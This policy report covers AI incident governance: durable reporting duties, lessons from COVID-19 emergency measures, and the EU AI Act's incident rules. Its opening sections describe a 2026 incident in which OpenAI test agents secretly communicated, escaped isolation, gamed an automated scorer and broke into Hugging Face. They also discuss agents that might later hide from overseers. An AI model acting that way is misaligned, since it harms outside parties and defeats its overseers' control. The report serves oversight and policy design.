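# Preparing durable AI incident governance before a warning shot

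## What an AI warning shot is and what can be prepared before it

AI incident governance is the body of laws, institutions and routines through which governments and companies find out about failures in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, respond to them and try to prevent a repeat. Most of it is new, and in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still described "AI incident" as an emerging term. Governments often write safety rules only after something has gone wrong, and many people who work on AI policy expect strict AI rules to follow a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a much larger danger while there is still time to act on it. How well governments handle this will depend partly on whether they have reporting duties, technical staff, emergency plans and draft laws ready before the incident.

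An AI warning shot is an incident whose cause could produce something much worse that people can still prevent. The incident itself can do serious harm, even cause deaths. A hiring program that turns away qualified applicants does real damage, but it matters because of that damage, not because it signals a greater danger. A catastrophe is not a warning shot either, because the large harm has already happened and whatever officials learn comes too late for the people it hit.

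A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm under slightly different conditions. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from that field to AI, defines the term almost the same way in its glossary. A near miss becomes a warning shot when it points to a much larger danger, and it is useful only if somebody notices it.

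Official definitions rarely cover either. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes sorting events by the harm they did or might do into hazards, incidents, serious incidents and disasters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that most policy definitions, including the one in the EU AI Act, depend on harm that has already happened. It also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect theirs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose reporting rules cover some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

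A measure is durable if it is still in force, staffed, funded and used years after the event that prompted it. All four conditions are necessary, because a reporting law can remain in force for a decade while the office that should read the reports has no engineers.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts datasets and over a million AI models. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running internal tests of how well several of its models could hack, and no human had directed the agents to target Hugging Face.

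Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site and had informed the police. It was still checking whether the intruders had touched customer data, and it did not know whose model the attack had used.

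OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, and on 20 July staff connected their findings to the break-in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part and called the event "unprecedented". Fuller accounts followed on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents in the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them, all meant to work in isolation, had found ways to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

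OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI was describing its own failure, but others with less at stake agreed. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, urges policymakers to treat the attack as a clear warning shot and compares it with two earlier cases to show what was new. In one, people used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber-espionage, but they directed and oversaw the operation. In the other, a later Claude model broke out of its test environment after a simulated user told it to, and it attacked no outside party. In the July incident, agents attacked an outside company without any such instruction.

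There were also near misses before the attack. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission, but this evidence did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how extensively the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

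### The dispute over planning for warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI had been arguing for years over whether to plan around events like this. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, makes the fullest case for doubt. It argues that an AI capable of overpowering humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first and leave people time to respond. Any disaster that people survive and learn from would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and the lessons might be about weak systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence.

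The same page argues that visible danger does not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Instead, the public sees a series of slightly more competent escape attempts, each less newsworthy than the last. Learning from an accident also requires people who can diagnose it. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. AI developers, the page argues, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

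OpenAI's August account is a partial answer to that last point. The company identified four patterns of behaviour behind the attack, including cheating on tests and refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, and showed that some of this behaviour had become more frequent during training. These findings help explain the attack, but they fall far short of identifying a specific fault that caused it.

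Critics have also called the term circular. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it convinces people of a danger, then "I will act after a warning shot" means "I will be convinced by whatever convinces me". A near miss leaves observers free to conclude that nothing terrible happened and that the worriers were wrong. If they conclude this often enough, they come to see alarming events as normal. A remark that Saunders quotes in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* fits this pattern. An OpenAI employee told TIME that the attack looked like a big warning shot from outside, while "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

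Defining a warning shot by what an event reveals avoids the circularity. Whether the event persuades anyone is then a separate question that evidence can answer. People will still disagree about what an event reveals, which is a good reason to keep the term "warning shot" out of statutes. A legal trigger should name facts that a company can check on the day of the event, such as unauthorised access to another firm's systems.

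Others think partial, ambiguous warning shots are likely and that preparation largely decides what follows from them. They point out that developers replace models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might act before it was able to succeed. Abilities are also uneven, and a system can be superb at hacking but poor at judging its chances. Both make failed attempts more plausible than a long period without incidents followed by one successful attack. People could react to a failed attempt well or badly, so preparing in advance could make a large difference. Some who hold this view also caution that people who expect warning shots may be tempted to hope for them, or to inflate weak evidence into one.

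The July 2026 attack supports the second camp on the narrow question, since a public, partial and fairly alarming failure did occur before any catastrophe, but it does little to settle whether another will. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says it might be the last clear one. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but later agents could try to hide. This concern does not depend on her forecast that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months. That forecast is a personal judgement, and readers of her essay questioned the path from there to a wider takeover.

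The two camps are closer on preparation than their dispute suggests. *If Anyone Builds It* tells readers not to wait for a clear alarm, and also holds that an alarm would help only a world that was already prepared. Its example is the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials who already wanted that war used a largely unrelated shock to get it. The example shows how people with a plan can use a shock, though it is not a model to follow. The camps still disagree about whether planning for the aftermath becomes an excuse to put off rules that legislatures could pass now. It need not, because a reporting duty or a well-staffed technical institute is useful whether or not a warning shot comes.

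### What it takes for a warning shot to change policy

Analysts have proposed conditions that an event must meet before it prompts governments to act. It must surprise people, and they must attribute it to AI. The backlash must target how companies develop AI, since a shock can just as easily lead people to demand more AI. A workable response must also be available. The events of July 2026 met these conditions unevenly.

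The incident surprised some people more than others. Cotra, who works on these risks professionally, had expected a few separate escapes and found hundreds of agents cooperating. Toner (2026), who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, treated the attack as inevitable in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Officials and the public had heard such forecasts too, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), they often dismissed them as hypothetical, so the event probably surprised them more. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar breaches by its models. A fourth or fifth case will startle fewer people, so later incidents may not have the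 same effect.

The attack's effects were also hard to feel. Hugging Face's users faced nothing comparable to the disruption that followed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. After criminals hit the company's billing systems, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.

Attribution went better, with some luck. *What happened*, a newsletter essay, reserves the term "clean warning shots" for cases where AI is unambiguously at the centre, and the July incident was one. But for five days the public knew only that some AI system had done it. The link to OpenAI came from the company's own alert and its decision to publish. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have kept quiet, since Hugging Face had not identified it. An engineered pandemic would be far harder to trace. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and proof that AI had helped to design a pathogen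 might exist only in a company's chat logs, if the company had kept them.

Even after the culprit was known, people disagreed about the cause. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects the lesson that "AI went rogue" and warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, and the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company ran its tests. If careless testing caused the attack, the remedy is a standard for test environments, but if the models' own tendencies caused it, better containment will work only for a while. The August findings support both explanations, so a sensible law would cover both.

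The backlash included the lawsuit and a bipartisan letter that US policymakers sent to OpenAI's chief executive on 3 August, but part of the reaction favoured more AI. Commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to build open defensive tools. The complaint that safeguards had blocked a defender was fair, but it also suited firms that want fewer limits on open models.

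UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) records that members of Congress introduced two bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, one of which built on a June draft. The bills were introduced before the facts were settled. In July, OpenAI believed that its agents had broken in to steal test answers. By late August, according to Cotra, the outside investigators had found that the agents already had a way to derive the answers, and that most of those in the attack wanted to learn how the scorer would judge them. Text written before an incident therefore needs a set date for someone to check it against what investigators later find.

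### The order of the work

Preparation begins with studying which past emergency measures outlasted the attention that produced them and which lapsed, with COVID-19 as the obvious large case. The reporting duty comes next, because officials cannot respond to an event they never hear about. They heard about the July attack only because two companies chose to publish. Drafters then have to test the reporting threshold, the legal conditions under which a company must report an event, against real cases. The July attack, for example, fell outside the loss-of-control clause in California's law because it injured nobody. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no earlier work that had tested such criteria on real incidents.

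Somebody in government must be able to understand the reports, so governments have to decide where to place the technical body that tests AI models and how to protect it from a change of administration. Emergency powers and response plans are for cases where a report describes a danger that is still unfolding. Draft laws are for the permanent rules that a legislature will want within weeks of a shock, which emergency powers should not cover. Keeping all of this in force comes last, but much of that is settled early, since legislators usually set the budget and any expiry date in the same text that creates the duty.

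## What lasted and what lapsed after COVID-19, and which lessons carry over to AI

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence of what happens to emergency measures after attention moves on. Governments adopted many in 2020, and more than six years later it is fairly clear which ones people still use. Most of the cases here come from the United States, where officials tied so many measures to formal declarations that we can see what stopped on which day, and usually why.

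### Reporting duties that ended with the emergency

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, renewed it 13 times and let it expire on 11 May 2023. The CARES Act, a relief law passed in March 2020, allowed HHS to require laboratories to send their COVID-19 test results to the federal government, but only during the emergency. In its *COVID-19 Laboratory Reporting Requirements Update* (2023), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told laboratories that this federal requirement would end with the emergency. States could still require them to report results under state law.

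*COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023) describes what data CDC lost and what it used instead. HHS could no longer require laboratories to report negative results. Without them, CDC could not use these reports to calculate the national share of tests that were positive, which helps distinguish a rise in infections from a rise in testing. It switched to an older network of about 450 laboratories that report voluntarily. Because some states had only one laboratory in that network, CDC published the figure by region instead of by state. It also stopped compiling weekly national case counts. In *End of COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Brings Changes to CDC Data Collection* (2023), the Network for Public Health Law described the result as a return to a fragmented system in which states and localities use their own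 legal authority.

The loss was smaller than it sounds, because CDC had several other sources and the laboratory reports were already a poor guide to infections. Laboratories ran about 17.4 million tests a week at the peak in January 2022 but reported fewer than 1 million a week by late April 2023, partly because people had started testing at home. Death certificates, once too slow to be useful, had become about as fast as the emergency death counts. CDC's agreements with states to share vaccination records also expired with the emergency, but Silk and colleagues noted that most states had signed extensions.

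The United States had a separate national emergency for COVID-19, which Congress and the president ended a month earlier. CDC (2023) told its partners that this did not affect its plans for collecting data. A reporting duty depends on the particular declaration named in the law, and few people outside an agency's legal office are likely to know which one.

In September 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, began requiring hospitals to report COVID-19 patients, beds and supplies. In August 2022, before the emergency ended, it adopted a rule that extended the requirement beyond the emergency, but only until 30 April 2024. CMS chose that date as a step towards ending the reports altogether.

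By the time the date approached, CMS had changed its mind. In *CoP Requirements for Hospitals and CAHs to Report Acute Respiratory Illnesses*, its 2024 proposal to bring the duty back, CMS noted that COVID-19 admissions in January 2024 were only modestly below the peaks of July and December 2022, and that CDC had no other source that matched hospital reports for speed, coverage and local detail. CMS proposed a start date of 1 October 2024, acknowledging that this would leave a five-month gap. It published the final rule on 28 August with a start date of 1 November, which extended the gap to six months.

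The gap in required hospital reporting from May to October 2024 resulted from scheduling, not from a decision that the United States could do without the data. CMS had fixed the end date two years earlier, and it put the replacement in its annual hospital payment rule, which has its own timetable for public comment, publication and entry into force. To avoid the gap, CMS would have had to start on the replacement a year earlier or extend the old requirement until the new one began. CDC kept the reporting system open in the meantime, so no one had to rebuild it in November, and in *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* it strongly encouraged hospitals to keep reporting voluntarily.

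The new duty is stronger than the old one because hospitals must meet it to take part in the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes, and most could not manage without the income. According to CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024), CMS reviews the reports every 28 days and sends a series of warning letters to any hospital that keeps failing to file. The hospital can then lose its Medicare agreement. The rule also requires hospitals to report matters such as staff and supply shortages during a declared national, state or local emergency over an infectious disease. CMS had proposed standing duties for future emergencies in its 2022 rule but did not finalise them (CMS, 2022), so it took two more years to put a provision for the next emergency into law.

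Hospitals opposed the new duty, as the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Hospitals push back on new rules to report capacity, COVID data*. CMS kept the duty but lightened it, so hospitals may now send weekly totals of new admissions and a snapshot of one day a week instead of daily figures. The collection has since continued through a change of administration. In *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2025), CDC estimated that hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis centres would spend about 1.7 million hours a year on the wider set of respiratory reports. In May 2026, CDC asked for comments on changing some of the questions but did not propose ending the collection, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2026).

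Both duties lapsed because of their wording. Congress tied laboratory reporting to an emergency, and CMS gave hospital reporting a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The hospital duty came back and has stayed because CMS attached it to participation in Medicare, which hospitals cannot easily leave. Lawmakers could make the same drafting mistakes with AI, but they would find the remedy harder to copy because AI companies depend on no comparable public payment. Government contracts come closest, but a company can decline those, so an AI reporting duty has to rely more on fines.

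### A power that existed before the pandemic

In early 2020 there was no approved test, drug or vaccine for COVID-19, and approval normally takes years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had a faster route, called emergency use authorisation. It allows the agency to permit an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one, when people face a serious threat and there is no adequate approved alternative.

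Congress created this power in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law centre at Harvard, found that Congress had bioterrorism in mind rather than a natural pandemic. The FDA used the power fairly sparingly over the next 16 years, most extensively against H1N1 influenza.

The procedure, which FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* sets out, has three steps:

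1. The secretary of health, homeland security or defence determines that there is a threat, or a significant potential for one, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent. Infectious diseases count as biological threats.
2. The health secretary declares that the threat justifies emergency use of a type of product, such as diagnostic tests.
3. FDA decides whether each individual product meets the legal criteria.

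None of these steps needs a new law. Congress also removed an earlier hurdle, as ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization* explains, so the health secretary no longer has to declare a formal public health emergency first. (ASPR is the preparedness office inside HHS.)

This allowed officials to move quickly. The health secretary completed the first two steps for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020, four days after declaring the public health emergency. In March, the secretary issued three more declarations for protective masks, other medical devices, and drugs and vaccines. FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and the Moderna vaccine a week later, according to the Federal Register (2025).

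Officials did not always use this power well. The first test that FDA authorised was CDC's own, which had a faulty component, and other laboratories needed separate authorisations before they could use theirs. FDA relaxed this policy only on 29 February 2020, after the country had lost several weeks. On 28 March it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, when it concluded from further evidence that the drug no longer met the legal criteria (FDA, *Emergency Use Authorization--Archived Information*). Authorising the drug was a bad decision, but the law allowed FDA to reverse it eleven weeks later.

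FDA's power to authorise products for emergency use does not depend on the public health emergency, so it continued after the emergency ended in May 2023. FDA revoked the emergency authorisations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025. On 29 June 2026, the health secretary determined that the remaining COVID-19 declarations were no longer justified. Those for tests, masks and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. The declaration for drugs and biological products will end on 29 June 2027, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Devices also have a transition arrangement, which hospital reporting lacked in 2024. FDA has said that it does not intend to object if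 a manufacturer keeps distributing a device while the agency considers its application for ordinary approval, provided that FDA accepted the application before the deadline.

Officials have also kept using the power for other threats. FDA authorised an mpox vaccine on 9 August 2022, the day the health secretary's declaration took effect. In August 2025 the secretary let FDA authorise animal drugs for emergency use against New World screwworm, a parasite that infests living animals. The latest declaration, ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (2026), is based on the defence secretary's finding in July 2026 that US forces faced a possible military emergency.

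Emergency use authorisation has lasted because Congress wrote it for a broad class of threats, put it in permanent law and let officials practise on smaller emergencies. It shows that a law passed after one shock can be ready for quite a different one. AI policy could copy the general wording and the practice, but may find it harder to keep industry support. FDA's power lifts a restriction, so manufacturers want the agency to use it and lose something if Congress repeals it. An AI emergency power would usually impose a restriction, such as an order to stop running a model, so the companies with most at stake would have a reason to weaken it between emergencies.

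### An office that Congress created and the White House emptied

President Obama's staff set up a White House team for global health threats after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, and in 2018 the first Trump administration merged it into other parts of the National Security Council. When the pandemic came, critics blamed this reorganisation for some of the slow response, though it is hard to establish how much difference it made. In December 2022 Congress tried to prevent a repeat by passing a statute that created a successor inside the White House, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which opened in 2023.

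*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) recommended a unit for AI similar to OPPR, which it described as detecting biological threats, ensuring the government had plans for them, keeping the president informed and coordinating the agencies. The AI unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers in an emergency. After the change of administration in January 2025, OPPR lost its director and almost all its staff. The statute was still in force, but it could not make a president appoint people or listen to them.

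Congress had fixed the weakness of 2018, when a president could close the team without anyone's approval. But OPPR's purpose was to advise the president, so it still depended on the president wanting that advice. When a president did not, nobody outside the White House lost a service they used every week. Hospital reporting is in a stronger position because career staff at CDC run it, and health departments, researchers and hospitals rely on the results and would complain if it stopped.

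AI governance has almost the same problem. The US and UK AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, began without even a statute. A law would protect such a body from being abolished by memo, but the body would also need a budget line, permanent staff and users outside the government in power.

### Monitoring that became routine, and monitoring that ended with the money

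People infected with the coronavirus shed it in their stool, so a laboratory can follow an outbreak by testing sewage, even if no one feels ill, sees a doctor or takes a test. CDC started the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. State and local health departments arrange the sampling and send the results to CDC, which standardizes and publishes them.

Wastewater monitoring did not need the emergency powers. CDC (2023) listed it among the data activities that the end of the emergency would not directly affect, and Silk and colleagues counted it among the sources that would continue with daily or weekly updates. CDC also set up a permanent division for coronaviruses and other respiratory viruses in 2023, as part of what it called the move from emergency to routine work. Sewage samples can also reveal other pathogens, including influenza and mpox, which gives health departments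 a reason to keep sampling after interest in COVID-19 has faded. But even as a routine programme, wastewater monitoring still needs federal money, and the White House's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed a deep cut to it.

The United Kingdom had a better way to track infections but gave it up. From April 2020, the Office for National Statistics, working with Oxford University and others, regularly swabbed people in a random sample of households, whether or not anyone had symptoms. Its estimates of how many people had the virus therefore didn't depend on who chose to get tested, and scientists in other countries envied the survey. It stopped collecting samples in March 2023. A smaller, temporary study ran through the following winter.

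Wastewater monitoring outlasted the British survey because it was cheaper to continue and useful for more than one purpose, not because of the quality of its data. The survey had to recruit participants, deliver kits to their homes and pay laboratories, all for one disease and with money that ministers had provided for the pandemic. Wastewater monitoring used existing treatment plants and public health staff.

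An AI company's security logs are a little like sewage, in that the company collects them anyway for its own reasons and they can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, as a security alert did at OpenAI in July. A reporting scheme that draws on such records should be easier to sustain than a special programme of government tests that needs new funding every year. However, public bodies own most treatment plants and can agree to share samples, whereas only the company can share its logs unless a law requires access.

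### States that took powers away

Emergency powers can also provoke a backlash that weakens the next response. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 US states that had passed laws limiting public health powers by September 2021. The Washington Post put the number at 30 or more by March 2023, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

In March 2021 Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto and gave itself the power to cancel public health orders. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency restrictions to 30 days unless lawmakers agreed to extend them. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension. Michigan went further and repealed a 1945 law the governor had relied on, after the state's highest court had ruled it unconstitutional.

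Some of these changes are reasonable. Many of the older laws suited floods and storms, which pass within weeks, and placed few limits on a governor who kept renewing an emergency for a year. Requiring a legislative vote after a month is a fair check on that power. Other states restricted everyday tools, such as masks and quarantine orders, and those limits could also hinder a response to measles or a new virus.

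Officials probably lost their powers partly because they used them for too long without asking the legislature, but party politics was also a cause. Attitudes to the pandemic split along party lines early on, and the states that curtailed powers most were not always the ones that had imposed the strictest rules. A time limit and an early vote would have removed only one of the grievances.

Unlike COVID-19 restrictions, a reporting duty or an order to suspend a test would fall on a few AI companies, and most people would never notice it. They would notice if a government switched off a model that millions of people and businesses used at work. Opposition could also weaken AI measures more quickly. The COVID-19 backlash moved through the states one legislature at a time, while AI companies could ask Congress for preemption, a single federal law that overrides state measures.

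### Which lessons carry over to AI

The lessons about legal drafting carry over almost unchanged, but the one about emergency triggers matters more for AI than it did for COVID-19. A duty that begins with an emergency declaration produces information only after officials have recognised the emergency. That is late but still useful for a virus that is already spreading, whereas it could be too late for an AI warning shot, so the duty to report has to apply in ordinary times. Once that basic duty is in place, the dormant duties in the hospital rule are a good model for what to add in a crisis, such as more frequent reports. The lessons from the six-month gap and the fate of OPPR also carry over, because both came from timetables, budgets and appointments, which work in much the same way for any subject.

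Compulsory reporting carries over in part. It would be easier to run for AI, because a regulator would deal with a handful of companies instead of thousands of hospitals, but each company holds information that nobody else has. If a hospital did not report, CDC could still look at neighbouring hospitals, death certificates and sewage. If an AI company does not report what its agents did in an internal test, there may be no other trace of it, particularly when the agents harmed no outsider who could complain. When CDC lost the laboratory reports in 2023, it coped by falling back on volunteers and other data, but an AI regulator could not count on having such substitutes. Regulators therefore need a way to check the reports they receive. Wasil and colleagues suggested regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, and auditors who work inside the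 companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

Leaving details to officials is worth copying, but the health agencies update their rules too slowly for AI. The hospital rule allows the health secretary to decide the format and frequency of reports, so CDC can revise its questions without a new law. Even so, CDC took six months to get from its first notice of one set of changes, on 16 June 2025, to its second, on 22 December, and it received only two comments in between. Updates under FDA's emergency powers have sometimes taken even longer. The health secretary made a determination about one strain of bird flu, H7N9, in 2013 and broadened it to pandemic influenza viruses in general only in July 2024. Influenza changes, but a test for it measures roughly the same thing from year to year. AI models change much faster, and new ones can fail in ways that nobody listed on the form. An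 AI regulator needs the power to change its questions within weeks, and some duty to explain the changes so that they are not arbitrary.

Turning an emergency programme into routine work would also be only partly possible for AI. CDC could hand work over to hospital infection-control teams, public laboratories and local health departments, which all existed before 2020 and had other work between emergencies. Governments have no comparable workforce for AI. Cybersecurity teams are the closest, and they could probably handle a break-in like the one in July, but working out why a model behaved as it did takes different skills. Governments would have to build much of the routine work before an emergency programme could become part of it. AI incidents are also less regular than respiratory viruses, which return every winter and give everyone a reason to keep the system working. An AI reporting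 office may go through long quiet periods in which a finance ministry questions the need for it. Regular exercises and a steady flow of near misses to study would help.

Managing the danger by case counts does not carry over to AI. During the pandemic, officials could tighten or relax their advice as hospital admissions in a county rose or fell. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reported AI incidents can mean that the systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have started to pay attention. To separate these explanations, one needs to know how much people use the systems and how many incidents go unreported, and for most kinds of AI nobody knows either.

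Self-driving cars are the exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate per mile. The news-based record of incidents was still thin. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 in a public database, with none in 57% of the months and an average reporting delay of 170 days. For fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, they had no comparable measure of use, so they estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects. They concluded that statistical models could not settle how serious a problem was, and proposed that panels of experts use the numbers to judge which phase it had reached, from "rare" to "endemic".

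This is sensible for common harms such as fraud, but it helps less with the events that matter most here. It is not obvious, for example, whether the July attack should count as one incident or hundreds. An AI regulator will learn more from investigating each serious case thoroughly, including how close it came to something worse, than from counting them.

### A durability checklist

Most of the failures above were visible in the text or the budget from the start. Anyone drafting a measure can look for them with a few questions:

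- **Legal basis.** Does the duty apply in ordinary times, or does it stop when an emergency declaration ends?
- **Renewal.** If there is a sunset clause, who has to start the renewal, and how long will it take? Does the old rule stay in force until the new one begins?
- **Consequences.** What does a company lose if it ignores the measure, and can it avoid the penalty by giving up a contract?
- **Staff and money.** Does the office have its own budget and permanent staff, and who outside the government would complain if it were empty?
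- **Everyday use.** Do people use the system between emergencies, and does it draw on records that companies already keep?
- **Revision.** Can officials change the list of events or the questions on the form within weeks, without a new law?
- **Limits.** If the measure is an emergency power, when does it expire, when does the legislature vote on it, and how can officials reverse a mistake?

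## What the incident-reporting laws require

The European Union and California already require companies to report serious failures of advanced AI. New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law. The EU and California duties don't depend on a declared emergency, unlike compulsory laboratory reporting for COVID-19, which ended when the emergency did. The EU and California duties differ a good deal in which companies must report, what counts as an incident and how soon companies must report it.

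The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state, contains two separate incident-reporting duties. One covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, and the other covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The duty for sensitive uses is more detailed, but for now it binds almost nobody.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

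A system is high-risk under the Act if it is used for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or assisting the police. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy. The company that develops the system and puts its name on it is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it is the "deployer".

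Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every item on the list is a harm that has already happened, so a provider does not have to report a near miss.

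The Act gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the duty. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the final version had still not appeared in July 2026. The draft is unfinished. Several lists end in a bracketed ellipsis where examples should follow, and the passage on the Commission's role is a single line about an alert system. The draft is still the best evidence of how the Commission reads the definition.

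The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "incident or malfunction" broadly, to include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. It also defines "indirectly" broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it makes the wrong diagnosis, the system has indirectly caused the harm to the patient. The test is whether the harm would have happened without the malfunction. The test applies only when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

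The Commission interprets the harms themselves much more narrowly. An infrastructure disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace or records that nobody can restore. On that reading, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 would probably not count. A provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should still file an initial report. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

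The item on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious", so taken literally it would cover any breach of equality or privacy law. The Commission would limit it to infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action. The limit is a reasonable way to keep a small office from receiving too many reports, but it means a provider has to judge the scale of a problem before it knows whether to report it.

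### Deadlines, recipients and overlapping rules

A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, gives the latest permitted dates, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states
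- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for any other serious incident

The provider can file an incomplete first report if it completes the report later. Deployers will often learn of an incident before the provider does. They must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

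Reports go to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission at once whether or not it acts. The Future of Privacy Forum found in July 2026 that only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had formally told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact.

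The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft lists overwriting training data, changing log files and updating software among the alterations to watch for. This rule suits AI particularly well because retraining a model can destroy the evidence.

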